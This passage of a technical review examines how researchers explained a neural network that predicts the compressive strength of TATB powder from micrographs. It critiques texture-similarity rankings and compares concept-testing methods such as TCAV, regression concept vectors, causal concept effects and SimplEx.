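Gallagher and colleagues had already found two links between texture and strength that avoid the built-in axis. The texture features in their random forest came from fixed filters, developed without any strength data. They also calculated a "fineness" for each micrograph by blurring it and measuring how much it changed:

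$$\text{fineness}=\frac{\sum_i |S_i-B_i|}{\sum_i S_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the original image and $B_i$ is its brightness after blurring. The blur removes fine marks but largely preserves strong edges, so a high value means the image contains a lot of fine detail. Lots with more fine detail had higher peak stress. The paper describes this correlation as clear but doesn't give a coefficient. Since the calculation involves no trained network, the correlation is better evidence than any of the 47 texture correlations that the appearance of the crystals varies with strength.

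Fineness might also explain much of the texture ranking. One could calculate the fineness of the texture pictures at the network's input size and compare it with their correlations. If the two rankings nearly matched, "dotted" and "crosshatched" might rank high because of their fine detail rather than their dots or crossed lines. Random groups of pictures, a common control in tests of concepts, would provide a further check.

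### The missing predictions for the texture pictures

Palmer and colleagues say they predicted the peak stress for each of the 5,640 texture pictures. They don't report any of these predictions, which would have been useful alongside the distances.

In *Explorations in Texture Learning* (2024), researchers gave the same texture pictures to networks trained to recognise the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet. For every texture and object, they recorded the share of that texture's pictures that a network assigned to the object. This links each texture to the network's outputs without measuring distances in a feature space.

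For the strength network, the equivalent would be the average predicted stress in each texture class. Higher predictions for "dotted" pictures than for "braided" ones would support the published signs. In the one-axis example, the predictions would follow the textures' positions and put them in nearly the same order as the closeness correlations. A close match in the real data would suggest that the correlations mainly repeat the network's predictions for the textures. A mismatch would suggest that other differences between the lots affect the distances.

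One limit of the predictions would be that they depend on the whole picture, whereas the distances use only the most salient location. Another is that the network learned only from crystals. Its outputs for cloth or skin could therefore lie far outside the range of real peak stresses, so the predictions' order would be more useful than their values in psi.

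## What the texture analysis says about the strength network

Palmer and colleagues explain their texture ranking by proposing that strong crystals have pitted surfaces and weak ones have cracks or loose layers. They say this confirms what the materials scientists already suspected. They measured how distances in the network's feature space vary with peak stress, and then based the explanation on a comparison of texture photographs with micrographs. They report no count of pits, cracks or loose layers in any lot.

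### Reading the textures as pits and cracks

Palmer and colleagues take "dotted", "flecked" and "perforated", all near the strong end of the ranking, as signs of microscopic pits. They reason that a glue binds the crystals together, and that a pitted crystal gives the glue more surface to stick to.

The tested samples probably contained no glue. Gallagher and colleagues describe pressing powder of the explosive TATB into cylinders at room temperature. They mention no binder, and neither do Liu and colleagues in their account of the same tests. Pits might still help without a binder, for instance if rough crystals grip each other better, but that different mechanism would need its own evidence. Any such reading would also have to account for "freckled", another spotted texture, which is near the weak end.

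At the weak end, Palmer and colleagues point to "braided", "stratified" and "striped", whose pictures contain long lines that run from one side to the other. They suggest that the network responds to cracks, or that the crystals have layers that separate like shale. Because the tests squeezed the samples, such layers would have to slide or split sideways rather than pull apart.

Crystal size also limits this reading. The network's input covers about 235 micrometres of the sample. In the weakest lot, N, particles narrower than 105 micrometres make up 84% of the volume, so a line across the whole frame would usually have to pass through several crystals. A shorter crack could still resemble part of a striped picture, but so could the long, straight edge of a large, defect-free crystal.

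The texture collection includes a class called "cracked". If weak lots have more cracks, they should be closer to this class than strong lots are. But "cracked" is in the middle of the ranking and has no particular correlation with strength. Palmer and colleagues explain this by saying that essentially every sample has cracks. Part of their evidence is that some textures were close to all the lots, but hubness could also explain that.

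Even if they are right, the reply weakens their account of the other textures. If all the lots are about equally cracked, cracks can't distinguish the weak ones from the strong ones. If some lots are much more cracked than others, and the class measures the difference, the correlation should have appeared.

A better defence would be that the "cracked" class shows the wrong kind of crack. If its photographs mostly show branching networks, as in dried mud, a straight split through a crystal might be closer to "stratified" than to "cracked". Experts could test this by sorting one lot's micrographs into cracked and intact, then comparing the two groups' distances to "stratified". All the images in a lot have the same measured strength, so differences in strength between lots could not explain a difference between the groups.

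Palmer and colleagues interpret "grid" and "bumpy" more loosely, and admit that the link between grids and strength is less obvious. They noticed that the best-correlating grid pictures have elements similar in size and distribution to strong crystals, and that the best-correlating bumpy pictures resemble weak crystals in the same way. They therefore take both classes to represent crystal size and distribution. This could be correct, but almost any texture has elements of some size, and choosing the best-correlating pictures first makes a resemblance easier to find. A stronger test would be to measure the spacing in all 240 pictures without looking at the correlations, then check whether the spacing predicts the correlations.

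### What happens when fine detail disappears

The best support for the idea of pits comes from the earlier study, which tested whether strong lots have more fine detail, such as pores and defects, and whether the predictive models rely on it.

To test the second claim, Gallagher and colleagues blurred the micrographs and looked for changes in the predicted stress. They used a bilateral filter, as in their fineness measure. This filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but preserves edges by giving little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. The filters were 6 to 30 pixels wide, or about 1.5 to 7.5 micrometres on the sample.

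Gallagher and colleagues repeated the leave-one-lot-out test with the random forest, blurring only the images of the held-out lot. For three strong lots, P, M and AP, the predicted stress fell once the filter removed detail up to 12 pixels (3 micrometres) across, with the largest drop between the 6-pixel and 12-pixel filters. The predictions for two weak lots, E and C, hardly changed, and they conclude that these lots had little fine detail to remove.

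Part of the contrast could come from how a random forest works. It averages the peak stresses of training lots, so it can't predict a value below the lowest of them. Predictions for a weak lot start near this minimum and can't fall as far. The forest had also trained only on sharp images, so the test shows how it handles unfamiliar images. Training a second forest on blurred images would show how much information about strength the fine detail adds.

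More importantly, Gallagher and colleagues write that their "models" rely on fine detail, but they ran this test only on the random forest, not on a CNN. A CNN trained on the same lots could rely on the outlines of the crystals instead. Both laboratory studies also shrank the micrographs from 1,024 to 384 pixels across before passing them to their CNNs. At that size, a 12-pixel mark becomes 4.5 pixels wide and should survive, but a 3-pixel pit becomes about one pixel and largely disappears. Blurring the micrographs and passing them through Palmer and colleagues' network would take little work and would show whether its predictions change as the forest's did.

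The first claim rests on the link between fineness and peak stress, which involves no predictive model. One weakness of the fineness measure is that it divides the change caused by blurring (here with the 30-pixel filter) by the total brightness, so it depends on how bright the image is. Suppose a microscope setting adds a constant $b$ to all $n$ pixels. The blurred image shifts by the same amount, so only the denominator changes:

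$$\text{fineness}=\frac{\sum_i |S_i-B_i|}{\sum_i S_i+nb}$$

$S_i$ and $B_i$ are the original and blurred brightness of pixel $i$ before the shift. If the average brightness is 100 and blurring changes a pixel by 10 on average, the fineness is 0.10. Adding 25 to every pixel reduces the fineness to 0.08, although the crystals have not changed.

Brightness also affects predictive models. *A study of real-world micrograph data quality and machine learning model robustness* examined thousands of micrographs of molecular solids in which brightness varied partly because of the microscope. Both random forests and a deep network predicted lower strength from brighter images, and adjusting the brightness afterwards reduced the problem but did not always remove it. Brightness is unlikely to explain the fineness result, because Gallagher and colleagues kept the brightness and contrast settings the same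 for all samples. Focus is a smaller concern. The microscope refocused only at every twentieth tile, and slight blur lowers a tile's fineness, but these errors should largely average out within each lot.

### Texture features, shape features and crystal size

The random forest had a lower error with texture features than with local-shape features (13% against 19%), which supports the same conclusion. The texture method applies a set of fixed filters to the image, reduces each response to a yes or no, and counts how often each combination occurs, giving 255 numbers per image. A TATB specialist had suggested looking at surface appearance, so the group had a physical reason to try these features before seeing the results.

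The shape method finds up to 128 distinctive points in each image, such as corners and blobs, and describes the pattern around each one. It then groups the descriptions into 20 clusters and records how those in each cluster differ from its centre. Gallagher and colleagues deliberately kept the number of clusters small. More points or clusters might have reduced the 19% error, so the result applies to these two methods rather than to texture and shape in general. The shape features also did better on several lots, including T, U, AP, W and AY.

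Gallagher and colleagues go further and conclude that the form, porosity and roughness of the crystals matter more than their size. They reason that the texture features capture the first three and the shape features capture size. This is questionable because the shape descriptors belong to a family designed to give similar results when an object is enlarged, so they measure size poorly. Texture features respond to the number of edges in an area, which is higher for a heap of small crystals than for a heap of large ones. Their lower error could therefore come partly from crystal size.

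### Generating a stronger-looking micrograph

A second group at the laboratory, led by Shusen Liu, altered a named property of the crystals in the micrographs and recorded how the predicted stress changed, rather than looking for familiar pictures that resemble the crystals. The journal version of this work is Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), *Attribution-Driven Explanation of the Deep Neural Network Model*.

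They chose four properties of the crystals: average size, porosity (small pinprick holes in the surface), spread of sizes, and how faceted they look (flat faces rather than rounded edges). Experts estimated each property for each lot on a scale from 0 to 1. Every image in a lot received the same estimate, so there were only 30 values per property.

The images came from a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, trained against it, classifies images as real or generated. Liu and colleagues first tried and failed to create micrographs from random numbers and a label. They then switched to a design that edits an existing image, previously used to change features such as hair colour in photographs of faces. Three materials scientists found the edited micrographs hard to tell from real ones and agreed that they showed the intended changes.

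The simpler of their two experiments varies one property at a time. They made 11 versions of a single micrograph, raising the crystal size setting from 0 to 1, and passed each through a CNN trained to predict peak stress. The prediction fell as the crystals grew. They repeated the experiment with all the tiles of a strong lot (M), a middling lot (AS) and a weak lot (N). Larger crystals lowered the prediction in all three, and more faceted crystals raised it. Porosity and the spread of sizes had no consistent effect.

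The other experiment starts from a target stress and searches for the smallest change in the properties that would reach it:

$$\min_{A'}\ \lambda\,\|p-R(G(I;A'))\|_2+\|A-A'\|_1$$

Here, $I$ is the micrograph, $A$ holds its four property values, and $A'$ holds the new ones. $G$ is the image editor, $R$ is the strength network, $p$ is the target stress, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to reaching the target. The last term favours changing only a few properties.

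The prediction for lot N rose when the crystals became smaller and more faceted, with more porosity and a wider spread of sizes. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a medium-strength lot, AT. In a strong lot, F, porosity changed differently, but only slightly. Averaged over whole lots, reducing crystal size seemed to raise the prediction most. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) describes the resulting images as showing a finer powder, with large particles broken up and smaller grains filling the gaps.

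The experts told Liu and colleagues that grinding is already a common way to strengthen TATB that fails its peak stress requirement. This is useful outside support because it comes from practice with real powder, but it doesn't isolate the effect of particle size. Grinding also widens the spread of sizes, which can help particles pack more densely, and it may roughen their surfaces.

The edits have a similar problem. Adding facets also made the crystals smaller and changed the spread of their sizes, so Liu and colleagues suspect that part of the apparent benefit of facets is due to size. Edits to size could also change other properties, because the editor learned what small crystals look like from only 30 lots. If the lots with small crystals also tended to have rough surfaces, the editor may add roughness whenever it reduces size. Even recreating a micrograph with its original property values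 can slightly shift the prediction, although the two images look the same to a person.

### Where the three lines of evidence agree

All three lines of evidence connect finer structure with higher strength. "Flecked" and "perforated" pictures are near the strong end of the texture ranking, micrographs of strong lots have more fine detail, and generated images with smaller crystals receive higher predictions. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies, because all three use the same 30 lots and peak stresses. The predictors also differ, as Palmer and colleagues explain a ResNet-50, the blurring test used a random forest, and Liu and colleagues edited images for a WideResNet, another CNN design.

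The studies disagree about which fine structure matters. Palmer and colleagues emphasise pits, and Gallagher and colleagues rank surface features above size, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments size had a consistent effect and porosity did not. Liu and colleagues define porosity as pinprick holes in the crystal surface, so their experiments are the closest anyone at the laboratory came to testing the pitting explanation on a CNN. The results give that explanation little support.

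The negative result isn't conclusive, though. The editor learned porosity from the experts' estimates, and Gallagher and colleagues suspect that such estimates miss the finest features. If so, the editor may have added only the larger holes.

Gallagher and colleagues reported the powder's surface area, measured by gas adsorption, and its particle size, measured by laser scattering, for 17 lots. The table shows eight of these lots, for which the laboratory's papers also indicate the strength. Gallagher and colleagues give surface area in grams per cubic centimetre, a unit of density, presumably by mistake for square metres per gram.

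| Lot | Peak stress | Surface area | Volume in particles under 35 µm | Volume in particles over 60 µm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | highest | 0.880 | 10% | 58% |
| M | high | 0.764 | 89% | 1% |
| P | high | 0.493 | 63% | 11% |
| AP | high | 0.421 | 21% | 63% |
| X | above average | 0.501 | 33% | 42% |
| AS | middling | 0.528 | 31% | 34% |
| E | low | 0.277 | 25% | 53% |
| N | lowest | 0.220 | 4% | 68% |

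Particle size alone can't explain these strengths. The strongest lot, AM, is almost as coarse as the weakest, N, but has four times the surface area. AP is strong and E is weak, even though AP has slightly more of its volume in large particles. M, by contrast, is a fine powder, as one would expect from the generated images.

By a rough calculation, smooth crystals could account for only a small part of AM's surface area. A cube of width $d$ and density $\rho$ has a surface area of $6/(\rho d)$ per unit of mass. Cubes 60 micrometres wide, with the pressed samples' density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, would have about 0.06 square metres per gram. AM has about 15 times as much. Its particles must therefore have a lot of fine structure, such as pits, cracks, thin plates or clumps of much smaller crystals that the laser measurement counts as single particles.

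Eight lots are too few for a firm conclusion, and AS has more surface area than two of the strong lots, P and AP. But the lots fit the view of Liu and colleagues that there is more than one way to reach a given peak stress. Small crystals and rough surfaces both add fine detail to a micrograph, so either would raise a measure of fineness, and "flecked" pictures could resemble both. Large, smooth crystals would have long edges and little surface detail, which could explain why weak lots are closer to "stratified" and "smeared" without any cracks.

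A physical experiment could distinguish the two possibilities. Engineers could sieve a rough lot and a smooth lot to the same range of particle sizes, press both identically and compare their strength. They could also run micrographs of the sieved powders through the CNN. If the rough powder was stronger but the CNN did not predict higher strength for it, that would suggest that surface detail affects the material's strength but the network does not use it.

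### What engineers can do with the textures

Palmer and colleagues use the nearest textures to spot abnormal micrographs behind bad predictions. They report that one can also compare lots by their average distances, and that the pictures can help guide how future batches are made. They say that showing the pictures to the engineers who make the material has been useful.

The paper includes no controlled test of this usefulness. It doesn't report how many engineers used the pictures, describe a batch that someone made differently as a result, or compare decisions made with and without the textures. Engineers could find an outlier without textures, because its activation vector would already be far from the others in its lot. The textures help engineers describe the difference in words, but it's unclear whether those descriptions lead them to the right fault.

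Palmer and colleagues also see potential savings in destructive testing. Most would come from the prediction, which replaces pressing and crushing a sample. The explanation would save money only if it helped engineers reach a good material in fewer attempts. In LLNL's *Machine learning accelerates high-performance materials development*, Gallagher describes the larger goal as telling experimentalists how to change the synthesis conditions to get a stronger material.

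Textures can't yet be turned into such advice. An engineer can't directly set a reactor to make "more dotted" material, and Palmer and colleagues do not connect the textures to temperatures, solvents or any other condition of synthesis. "Smaller crystals" is easier to act on, since grinding is an established process. Even then, the scientists "still have to figure out how to make it", Anna Hiszpanski, a materials scientist on the project, told LLNL.

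## Testing whether the network uses a concept

A texture correlation shows that lots get closer to a texture as they get stronger. The network may still not use that texture, because two properties can rise together even when only one of them affects the prediction.

Suppose a network reduces every image to two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and its predicted strength is $z_1$. Three lots lie at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose also that $z_1$ rises as the crystals get smaller, $z_2$ rises with the number of surface dots, and the lots with smaller crystals happen to have more dots. A dotted texture lies at (0, 3). Its distances from the three lots are 4.12, 3 and 2.24, which correlate with strength at about −0.99, so "dotted" would come near the top of a texture ranking. But the derivative of the output along $z_2$ is zero, so changing $z_2$ alone doesn't change the prediction. The prediction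 therefore doesn't depend on the dots, even though the network encodes them and they vary with strength.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a way to measure this derivative for any concept that people can illustrate with pictures.

To find out whether stripes affect the answer "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, runs both through the trained network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups. The arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped group, is the concept direction $v$. Next, the analyst takes photographs of zebras and calculates how fast the zebra score would change if each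 photograph's activations moved slightly along $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of activations for picture $x$, $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into a zebra score, and $\nabla h$ is the gradient of that score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S$ is positive. A TCAV score of 1 means that a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for every zebra picture, and 0.5 means that it raises the zebra score as often as it lowers it.

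Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even if nothing distinguishes them. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each with new random pictures, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, a CNN trained on ImageNet, "dotted" also had a high score for "zebra", but it failed the test. Among the directions that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

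The test can miss flaws in the concept pictures, because only the random pictures change from run to run. A flaw such as the faces in the "freckled" class would affect every run equally, so its effect could be mistaken for a consistent result.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew how much the networks relied on each concept. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each, and varied how often the word matched the picture. Each network's accuracy on photographs without words showed how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores reflected this. For cucumbers, both reliance on the picture and the picture's TCAV score grew as the words matched less often.

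In one example, a network graded eye damage from diabetes. Aneurysms more typical of moderate damage had a fairly high TCAV score for the "mild" grade, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight.

### Concepts that come in degrees

TCAV sorts pictures into those with a concept and those without it, which works poorly for properties that vary by degree, such as crystal size. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) replaces the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the property's measured value in each picture from the activations. The regression's coefficients form the concept direction, which points towards larger values of the property. The derivative of the output along this direction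 has the same meaning as in TCAV.

Their network sorted patches of breast lymph node tissue into tumour and non-tumour. They took 300 breast tissue patches in which experts had outlined the cell nuclei, and measured the shape and texture of the nuclei. To summarise the derivatives, they proposed an index that takes size as well as sign into account:

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the property that the linear formula explains, and $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivatives. The index is large if the activations predict the property well and the derivatives agree with one another. Dividing each concept's index by the largest absolute value puts all the concepts on a scale from −1 to 1.

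Texture contrast, which measures brightness differences within the nuclei, had a correlation of 0.41 with the network's output, a TCAV score of 0.75 and a $Br$ of 0.25. Another texture measure, also called "correlation", had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a $Br$ of −1, so higher values pushed the output towards non-tumour. The rescaling always gives the strongest concept a $Br$ of 1 or −1, so the 0.25 only means that contrast's score was a quarter of the size of the strongest concept's.

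The Euler coefficient counts a shape's separate pieces minus its holes. The quality of its fit varied widely between runs, which suggests that the fitted directions were more or less random. Its $Br$ was close to zero (p = 1.0), whereas the TCAV analysis did not rule the concept out (p = 0.01). Including the quality of the fit therefore helped to screen out a direction with no clear meaning.

### Applying the tests to the strength network

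The 47 texture classes could also supply the concept pictures for the strength network. Palmer and colleagues found their best results in the last stage, but ordinary TCAV works poorly there. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that if the rest of the network is only an average and a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every picture, so each direction scores exactly 0 or 1. $Br$ also fails, because the derivatives don't vary and $\hat\sigma$ is therefore zero.

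The size of the derivative is still meaningful, and it has a simple interpretation. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, list several ways to compute a concept direction, one of which subtracts the average activations of the non-concept pictures from those of the concept pictures. If the strength network has the standard ending, with final weights $w$, and the activations are averages over the grid, this gives

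$$w\cdot v=w\cdot(\mu_{\text{dotted}}-\mu_{\text{random}})=\bar y_{\text{dotted}}-\bar y_{\text{random}}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average activation vector and $\bar y$ is its average predicted stress. The concept test in the last stage is therefore just the difference between the predictions for dotted pictures and for random ones, which Palmer and colleagues could have calculated from the texture predictions that they didn't report.

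The gradient does vary between micrographs one stage earlier. An analyst could find a direction there that separates the 120 "dotted" pictures from 120 pictures drawn from the other classes, then compute the derivative of the predicted stress along that direction for each micrograph. Using micrographs as the comparison pictures would be a mistake, because the direction would then mainly separate web photographs from micrographs. As a control, the analyst could find directions that separate two groups drawn at random from the whole collection. If "dotted" did no better than these random directions despite its texture correlation of 0.84, it would be like the texture in the two-activation example.

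This stage has 495,616 numbers per picture, so a linear classifier can almost always separate 120 pictures from another 120 perfectly, whatever they show. The analyst would need to check the classifier's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on, and could average over the positions to leave 1,024 numbers per picture.

Kim and colleagues also train directions between two related concepts, which would suit the puzzle of "flecked" and "freckled". A direction from one class to the other would show whether the predicted stress changes with whatever distinguishes the two sets of pictures. It would not show whether that difference is in the spots or the faces.

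The texture pictures are also very unlike crystals. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, avoided a similar mismatch by using skin images labelled by dermatologists to find their directions. The equivalent here would be a set of labelled micrographs. Lucieri and colleagues ruled out regression because features of skin lesions are hard to quantify, but some properties of crystal images are easy to measure. For example, fineness, the measure of small detail that Gallagher and colleagues used, gives a number for every micrograph.

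Fitting fineness across lots would bring back the original problem. In the two-activation example, suppose an analyst measures the dots in the three lots and fits the measurements to the activations. Because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal in every lot, the analyst can't tell from the data which one reflects the dots. The smallest coefficients that fit are 0.5 for each, so the output has a positive derivative along the fitted "dots" direction even though it ignores the dots. Subtracting each lot's average fineness and average activations before the fit would work better, because it leaves only differences within lots. All the images in a lot have the same measured stress, so the remaining differences in fineness can't correlate with it.

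### Noisy directions and the choice of random pictures

The non-concept pictures affect a concept direction as much as the concept pictures do. In *Concept activation vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived the average and spread of several kinds of direction. They warn that the result can depend strongly on the choice of non-concept pictures, which is rather arbitrary.

In the two-activation example, if the random pictures are centred on (0, 0), the direction to the texture at (0, 3) runs straight along $z_2$ and the derivative is zero. If their centre is at (−0.3, 0), the direction tilts slightly towards higher $z_1$ and the derivative is about 0.1. If it is at (0.3, 0), the derivative is about −0.1. The last two derivatives are small, but TCAV counts only their signs, so moving the centre from (−0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0) changes the score from 1 to 0.

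More pictures don't always solve this. As Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) show in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the variance of a direction falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of random pictures N grows. But if the true derivative is zero, the estimate keeps landing on either side of zero, however close it gets. Schnoor, Said and colleagues compare the resulting score to a coin flip. They replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

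$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

$S_i$ is the derivative for picture $i$, $\tau_i$ is the uncertainty in $S_i$ that comes from estimating the direction with a limited number of pictures, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. A derivative one tenth the size of its uncertainty counts as 0.54 instead of 1, and one three times its uncertainty counts as 0.999. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the true derivative is positive. They also recommend using all the available pictures to find one good direction instead of dividing the pictures among many directions, as the usual repeated runs do.

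This fixes the instability, but the score still doesn't measure the size of an effect. With enough pictures, the uncertainty becomes so small that even a tiny positive derivative scores close to 1. For the crystals, the average derivative in psi would be worth reporting alongside the score.

### Disagreement between layers and dependence on position

TCAV tests one layer at a time, and its results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues tested the concept "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Near the end of the network, stripes had a positive influence on the "tiger" and "leopard" predictions, but TCAV found no sensitivity to stripes in earlier layers. The linear classifiers recognised stripes with more than 96% accuracy in all the layers tested, so poor concept directions don't explain the difference.

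Nicolson and colleagues also asked whether directions in two layers can be equivalent, meaning that a step along one always has the same effect as a step along the other. They prove that this requires the layers in between to compute a linear function plus, at most, a repeating pattern whose period is exactly the concept direction. A ReLU step generally breaks this condition, so each layer's direction tests a somewhat different version of "striped". Across 16 concepts and six classes, total disagreement, with layers split evenly between positive and negative influence, occurred in about 2% of cases, and substantial disagreement in 14%. The researchers recommend testing several layers and drawing no conclusion when the results conflict.

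*GCAV* (2025) describes another method, which aligns the directions from different layers and merges them into one. The merged direction gives much more consistent scores, but they could still be wrong. If "dotted" means fine grain in an early layer and a regular arrangement in a later one, merging the two directions would hide a difference that an engineer might want to know about.

Concept directions can also depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Directions from pictures with stripes on the left had high scores for this class, but those from pictures with stripes on the right often did no better than random directions. They detect this dependence by rearranging the direction into the layer's grid and plotting its length at each position. An uneven map suggests that the direction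 depends on position. In the strength network, averaging over the grid would remove this dependence and lose little information, because position matters little in these micrographs.

### Concepts that occur together

Correlated concepts are harder to deal with. In another synthetic experiment, Nicolson and colleagues made triangles the only shape that could be red. The class "striped triangles" didn't depend on colour, yet "red" had a high TCAV score for it, because the directions for "red" and "triangle" had become similar. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they concluded that it probably didn't use colour. That evidence is incomplete, because a network could recognise every triangle by its shape even if red also raised the class score. Recolouring the triangles and checking whether the score changes would test this directly.

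Nicolson and colleagues advise comparing the directions of related concepts before interpreting any scores. They did this for a melanoma classifier, using skin images labelled for 12 medical features. When they used random skin images for comparison, the linear classifiers recognised the medical features with only 50 to 65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using images without the feature instead raised accuracy to 60 to 75%, but the direction for "regular vascular structures" was then closer to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. They concluded that neither set of directions could give meaningful scores, even though many of the scores were consistent between layers and matched medical expectations.

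*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) accounts for correlations between concepts by scoring them all together, with the correct answer (such as the diagnosis) included as one of the variables. The method finds the combinations of concepts that vary most strongly with combinations of activations. It then adds the concepts one at a time, starting with the largest contributor, and credits each only with variation that the earlier ones have not explained. The result is the share of a layer's variation that each concept explains, plus the share that none of them explains.

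The researchers tested ICON on a skin cancer network that had never seen a microscope-lens mark during training. They added the mark to the test images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A standard method that checks only whether the activations reveal the mark assigned the mark up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. For networks trained with the mark on melanoma images, ICON's figure rose to 43% as the mark became more common. ICON also identified sex as the main influence on a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. When the researchers retrained that network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, the network's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%, close to chance.

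ICON is well suited to finding shortcuts but less suited to explaining a network that is right for good reasons. Suppose the strength network predicts accurately because it detects pits, and pits really do make the material stronger. The measured strength would then follow the network's activations at least as closely as any measure of pits, so ICON would attribute the activations mostly to strength. The 30 lots are also a limit, because ICON needed about 250 samples in simulations before its error levelled off. Rane and colleagues stress that the method is observational and that its results need follow-up tests.

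### Why a derivative is not an edit

All these methods analyse activations, and none of them changes the picture. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept as the average difference in the output between images with and without it, when everything else stays the same:

$$\text{CaCE}=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

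The term $do(C=1)$ means that someone puts the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already contain it. One experiment compared the effect of adding a concept with TCAV, using networks trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The experiment varied how often each kind of bar was red instead of green. Any bar could be recoloured, so the true effect of colour was known.

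| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the first row, recolouring the bars made no difference to the output, but the TCAV score was well above the neutral 0.5. The TCAV score is a share of images and the other column gives the size of an effect, so 0.96 can't be read as an overestimate of 0.39. Goyal and colleagues also don't report the random-picture test for these scores, and that test might have ruled out the 0.76. Even so, the table shows that an analyst can't tell from a high TCAV score whether changing the concept would change the output.

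One reason is that a derivative describes only a very small step. If a network's output is zero until an activation exceeds 1 and rises after that, the derivative at 0.5 is zero, although raising the activation to 3 would increase the output. Another reason is that a step along a concept direction may lead to activations that no real image produces. Editing an image also rarely moves the activations along just one direction. In the two-activation example, drawing dots on a micrograph might shift its activations by (0.5, 1) because the dots also make the crystals look smaller. The predicted strength would then rise by 0.5, even though the derivative along $z_2$ is zero.

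For ordinary photographs, Goyal and colleagues train an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. On the bars, one version of this approach gave estimated effects of 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59 for the four rows of the table, close to the true values. The generator can still confuse concepts that occur together in its training images. This is also the main doubt about Liu and colleagues' edited micrographs.

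Goyal and colleagues ran a check that would also work for the crystals. They gave each image a random, meaningless label, trained the generator with it, and confirmed that switching the label hardly affected the classifier (an effect of 0.003). Liu's group could do the same with a meaningless property, then repeat the test with one random value per lot, just as their expert ratings have one value per lot. If switching the lot-level property changed the predicted stress, the editor would be copying the general appearance of particular lots, and its edits to crystal size or porosity could have the same fault.

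## Matching highlighted parts to example images, and what people gain

Concept testing starts from a word and measures how the network's output responds to it, whereas explaining by example starts from an image and looks for others that draw a similar response. Palmer and colleagues did the latter with textures, but their lists of nearest textures don't show whether the pictures are close enough to account for the micrograph, or which part of a picture matches which part of the crystals. Two other methods provide this information, and several experiments have measured what people learn from heatmaps and example images.

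### Describing an image as a mixture of examples

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which approximates an image's activation vector by a weighted average of the vectors of other images. The user chooses these other images (the corpus), which don't have to come from the training set. A doctor could choose images of patients they know, and an engineer could choose textures or micrographs that are easy to describe.

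Let $h$ be the image's activation vector just before the final step of the network, and $h_c$ the vector of corpus image $c$. SimplEx searches for the weights $w_c$ that bring the mixture as close to $h$ as possible:

$$\hat h=\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c\,h_c,\qquad w_c\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c=1,\qquad r=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert$$

The corpus residual is the distance $r$ that remains with the best weights. If it is large, no mixture of the chosen examples closely reproduces the image's vector.

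In the earlier two-filter example, the micrograph is at (4, 0), texture A at (8, 0) and texture B at (1, 1). B is the nearer texture, at a distance of 3.2. A mixture of 44% A and 56% B lies at (4.08, 0.56), only 0.57 from the micrograph, so it approximates the micrograph far better than either texture alone. If we add a blank picture at (0, 0), a mixture of half A and half blank reproduces the micrograph exactly, and the weight of B drops to zero. A texture's weight therefore depends on which other pictures are in the corpus.

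If the network's last step is a weighted sum, the same weights also apply to the predictions. In a strength network with the standard ResNet-50 ending, mixing 60% of the activations from an image with a predicted stress of 1,200 psi and 40% of those from one with 2,000 psi gives a predicted stress of 1,520 psi. The mixture's prediction differs from the micrograph's own by at most the residual multiplied by the length of the final weight vector. This works for activations averaged over the whole grid, which the last step receives, but not for the single-location vectors that Palmer and colleagues used.

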